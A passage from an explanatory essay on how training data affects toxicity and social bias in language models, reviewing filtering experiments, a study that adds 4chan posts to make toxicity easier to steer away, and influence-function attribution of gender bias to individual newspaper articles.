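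Removing half of the hostile sentences had a weak effect because the remaining half was enough to teach the model most of the pattern. This counts against the claim that models take up views in proportion to their frequency. If they did, halving the hostile sentences should have removed a large part of the added hostility. A developer whose filter catches half of the hateful pages might likewise see little improvement.

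Devitt, in *AI Mirrors Human Bias*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that removing praise for "us" also reduced hostility towards "them". This would be a good example of harmless text causing a harmful bias, but the reduction could partly result from how the study defines hostility. If 40% of "They are" sentences and 20% of "We are" sentences are negative, the odds ratio is 2.7. If the "We are" figure rises to 30%, the ratio falls to 1.6, even though the model is just as negative about "them" as before.

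This is more plausible given an earlier version of the paper, in which Hu and colleagues report that removing the praise made the "We are" sentences more neutral. Reporting the change in "They are" sentences separately would be clearer.

The researchers chose which sentences to delete by searching for words such as "we" and "they" and scoring each sentence's sentiment, which closely matches what the test measures. None of the seven versions deleted an equal number of neutral sentences as a control. The experiment therefore shows that changing a pattern in the data changes the same pattern in the model, but it is weaker evidence about racial or age stereotypes, which a model can pick up from many kinds of sentences.

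### Toxicity filters before 2025

Earlier experiments on filtering mostly measured toxic language, because developers wanted models that didn't insult people. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre's team trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections from C4 and the Pile. Stricter toxicity filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. Removing the least toxic documents instead produced the models that were best at recognising toxicity.

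Filtering also made the models worse at unrelated questions. The strictest filter kept 61% of C4 and lowered the average score by 2.7%. The researchers acknowledge that having less training data may explain this, since they didn't compare against removing random documents. But filters that selected for quality improved the scores even when they discarded similar amounts, so the amount of text can't be the only factor.

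The filters removed 24% of C4 at a Perspective threshold of 0.5, while audits that used the same threshold on other corpora classed less than 5% of documents as toxic. The greater length of C4's toxic documents seems unlikely to explain such a large difference. Some of the lost ability may therefore come from removing text that other audits would have classed as harmless.

In another set of experiments, the researchers removed one source at a time from the Pile. The table shows the average change in three measures of how often a model writes toxic text, compared with a model trained on the full Pile.

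| Source removed | Share of the data | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% |
| Chat logs, emails, subtitles and similar text | 1.2% | +0.4% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% |

Removing books had a larger effect on toxicity than removing Common Crawl, although books made up a much smaller part of the data. One reason is that novels contain insults and sex scenes, which raise toxicity scores. The measure closest to social bias was the share of toxic continuations for prompts that mentioned gender, race or religion. It was 4.6% with the full data and between 4.0% and 4.8% after each removal, with all differences within the margin of error. Removing a source could therefore make a model's output less toxic overall without clearly changing how it wrote about particular groups.

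### Politer models can have stronger stereotypes

Less toxic text doesn't necessarily contain less stereotyping. *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares how often pronouns appear with occupations in Wikipedia and in a collection of web text. Many of the differences weren't statistically significant, but "professor" was more strongly associated with masculine pronouns in Wikipedia than in the web text, and "model" was more strongly associated with feminine ones. One likely reason is that the vast majority of Wikipedia's biographies are about men.

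Replacing web pages with Wikipedia articles could therefore produce a model that insults people less often but is more likely to assume that a professor is a man. A toxicity classifier would detect the drop in insults but not the increase in gender stereotyping.

### Adding toxic text to make it easier to suppress

A model's final behaviour also depends on how well post-training can control what it learned earlier. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether a model trained on more toxic text is easier to make polite. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on C4, which they treated as almost completely clean, and added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. They kept the amount of C4 constant while raising the toxic share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained two models for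 each mixture.

Their reasoning starts from the way a network stores concepts. A network can represent a concept as a direction in its internal values, much as a word embedding is an arrow. It has to represent more concepts than it has independent directions, so some of them overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction for concept $i$, with a length of 1, its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other concept:

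$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement of 0 means the concept has a direction independent of all the others, and 1 means it shares its direction with another concept. In a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, patterns rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and they became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them.

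Entanglement matters because developers can suppress a concept by pushing the model's internal values away from that concept's direction while the model writes, a method known as steering. If toxicity overlaps with another concept by 0.8, pushing the values 10 units away from toxicity moves them 8 units away from the other concept. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is 3 units. If more toxic examples give toxicity a more separate direction, developers can suppress it more strongly with less effect on other concepts.

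The researchers looked for such a direction in the real models by training simple classifiers to recognise toxic text from the values inside each attention head, a part of the network that combines information from different words. Adding 25% 4chan posts to the training data raised the classifiers' average accuracy by only about one percentage point. But more heads gave high accuracy, which matters because steering uses only the 30 best heads.

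The next table compares the models trained with no 4chan posts and with 10% 4chan posts. The prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of statements about 13 minority groups, and Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The last two columns show the models' error in predicting ordinary web text.

| Later treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Error, no 4chan | Error, 10% 4chan |
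|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Training on preferences | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the other model without treatment, but less toxic with any of the treatments. The benefit was largest when about 10% of the training text was toxic and shrank at higher proportions.

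Equally strong steering damaged the 4chan model's language more, so comparing the two columns within each row exaggerates the benefit. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under medium steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 against 28.3) and had a lower error. On RealToxicityPrompts, another common test, the two were almost equally toxic at those settings (20.1 and 20.4). The advantage is therefore real on at least one test, but smaller than the most dramatic figures suggest.

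The experiment also lacks a control that adds the same amount of harmless forum text. The 4chan models trained on more text overall, and forum posts differ from most web pages in style as well as hostility, so some of the improvement could come from the extra text or the style. A more serious limitation for explaining social bias is that Li and colleagues measured toxicity, not stereotypes.

Even so, the results weaken the case for a simple link between the amount of harmful text in a corpus and the finished assistant's behaviour. More toxic data made the untreated model worse but the treated model better. This fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o has a "toxic persona" that developers could strengthen or suppress after pretraining. Relying on steering would be risky for a company that publishes a model's parameters, because users can then run the model without it.

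### Measuring one document's contribution

Deleting a whole category of text can't show which documents within it matter. Data attribution estimates the contribution of each document separately. Brunet and colleagues define a document's *differential bias* as the change in bias caused by removing it. For a document $d$ in a corpus $C$,

$$\Delta_d B = B(C) - B(C \text{ without } d)$$

Here $B$ is the bias of the word embeddings trained on the corpus, measured with WEAT. A positive value means the document increases the bias, and a negative value means the document reduces it.

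Computing this exactly would require retraining the embeddings once for each of the 1.4 million articles in the *New York Times* corpus, so the researchers used influence functions, a statistical method that estimates the result of retraining.

An influence function estimates how removing one training example would change a trained model, based on how strongly that example affects the parameters and how strongly the other examples resist the change. An average can be estimated in a similar way. Suppose 100 numbers have an average of 5, and one of them is 15. That number is 10 above the average and has a weight of one in 100, so removing it should lower the average by about 0.1, to 4.9. The exact answer is 4.899.

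For the embedding of word $i$, the estimate is

$$\tilde{w}_i \approx w_i - \frac{1}{V} H_i^{-1} \left[ \nabla L(\tilde{X}_i) - \nabla L(X_i) \right]$$

The original embedding is $w_i$, and $\tilde{w}_i$ is the estimate after removing the document. $X_i$ gives how often the word appears near each of the other words, $\tilde{X}_i$ gives the same counts without the document, and $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. The gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the training error changes when the embedding moves, and the difference in brackets is how much removing the document changes that gradient. The matrix $H_i$ measures how steeply the error rises around the current embedding, and the steeper the rise, the less the embedding will move.

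For the *New York Times* embeddings, the full matrix would have about 86 million rows and as many columns. The researchers simplified the problem by treating some parameters as fixed, which left a separate 200-by-200 matrix for each word. WEAT depends on only a few dozen words, so the program could estimate every article's effect by updating those words' vectors alone.

### A small share of articles with a large effect

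To check the estimates, the researchers removed groups of articles and retrained the embeddings five times for each group. They used groups because the effect of removing a typical article is smaller than the random differences between training runs. The predicted and actual bias scores agreed almost perfectly (r² of at least 0.985), although the method underestimated the change when the bias reversed direction.

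Most articles had almost no effect on the association of science with men and the arts with women, but removing the 1,000 that increased it most, or 0.07% of the corpus, reversed it. Removing the 10,000 most influential articles before training embeddings with word2vec, a different program, also lowered the WEAT score from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing 10,000 random articles had no clear effect on embeddings from the original program, so the size of the deletion doesn't explain the result.

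Simple word counts were much worse at finding the influential documents. In a smaller test on Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles that PMI identified as most biased lowered the score by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten that influence functions identified.

The influential newspaper articles were mostly ordinary reports. They included the obituaries of male astronomers and a report about an engineer's warning of damage to a space shuttle. The articles that reduced the bias most included interviews with female scientists and doctors, several reports about oestrogen, and "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky". The last article describes discrimination, but it also puts words for women near words for astronomy, so a filter that removed discussions of sexism could strengthen the stereotype.

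This is good evidence that ordinary text can cause a measurable gender bias, since the researchers removed the articles and retrained. But part of the effect comes from a weakness in WEAT, which gives every word in a list equal weight even though the embeddings of rare words are easy to change. "Astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their lists, and many of the most influential articles contained one of them. Removing the 1,000 articles could therefore reverse the score even if most of what the newspaper implied about women and science came from other articles.

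### Attribution in large language models

Influence functions are harder to apply to a large language model. The formula assumes that the training error has a single lowest point and that the model has reached it, and neither is generally true of these models. The matrix in the formula is also far too big to compute directly, with a billion billion entries for a model with 1 billion parameters, so researchers have to use rougher approximations. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, but they searched only part of the training data.

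Methods for tracing a model's output to its training data can also disagree. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares several families of these methods and warns that relying on a single one may give an incomplete view of which data influenced a model. It also points out that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. For example, a developer accused of training on racist web pages could report only the method that attributes a biased answer to newspapers.

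Duplicates also cause a problem for any method based on removing one document at a time. If a racist essay appears on 50 websites, deleting one copy may change almost nothing, because the model can learn the same words from the other 49. Each copy would seem unimportant even if the essay had a large effect. Researchers would need to group the copies and estimate their effect together.

Attribution could still help narrow the search. Researchers could take a model's biased hiring decision, use several methods to find the documents that seem to have influenced it most, and have people label them as hostile or ordinary. They could then train small models with each group of documents removed, and a control model with similar text of little estimated influence removed. This would bring the test Brunet's team used for word embeddings closer to decisions that affect people, although results from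 small models would still need checking in larger ones.
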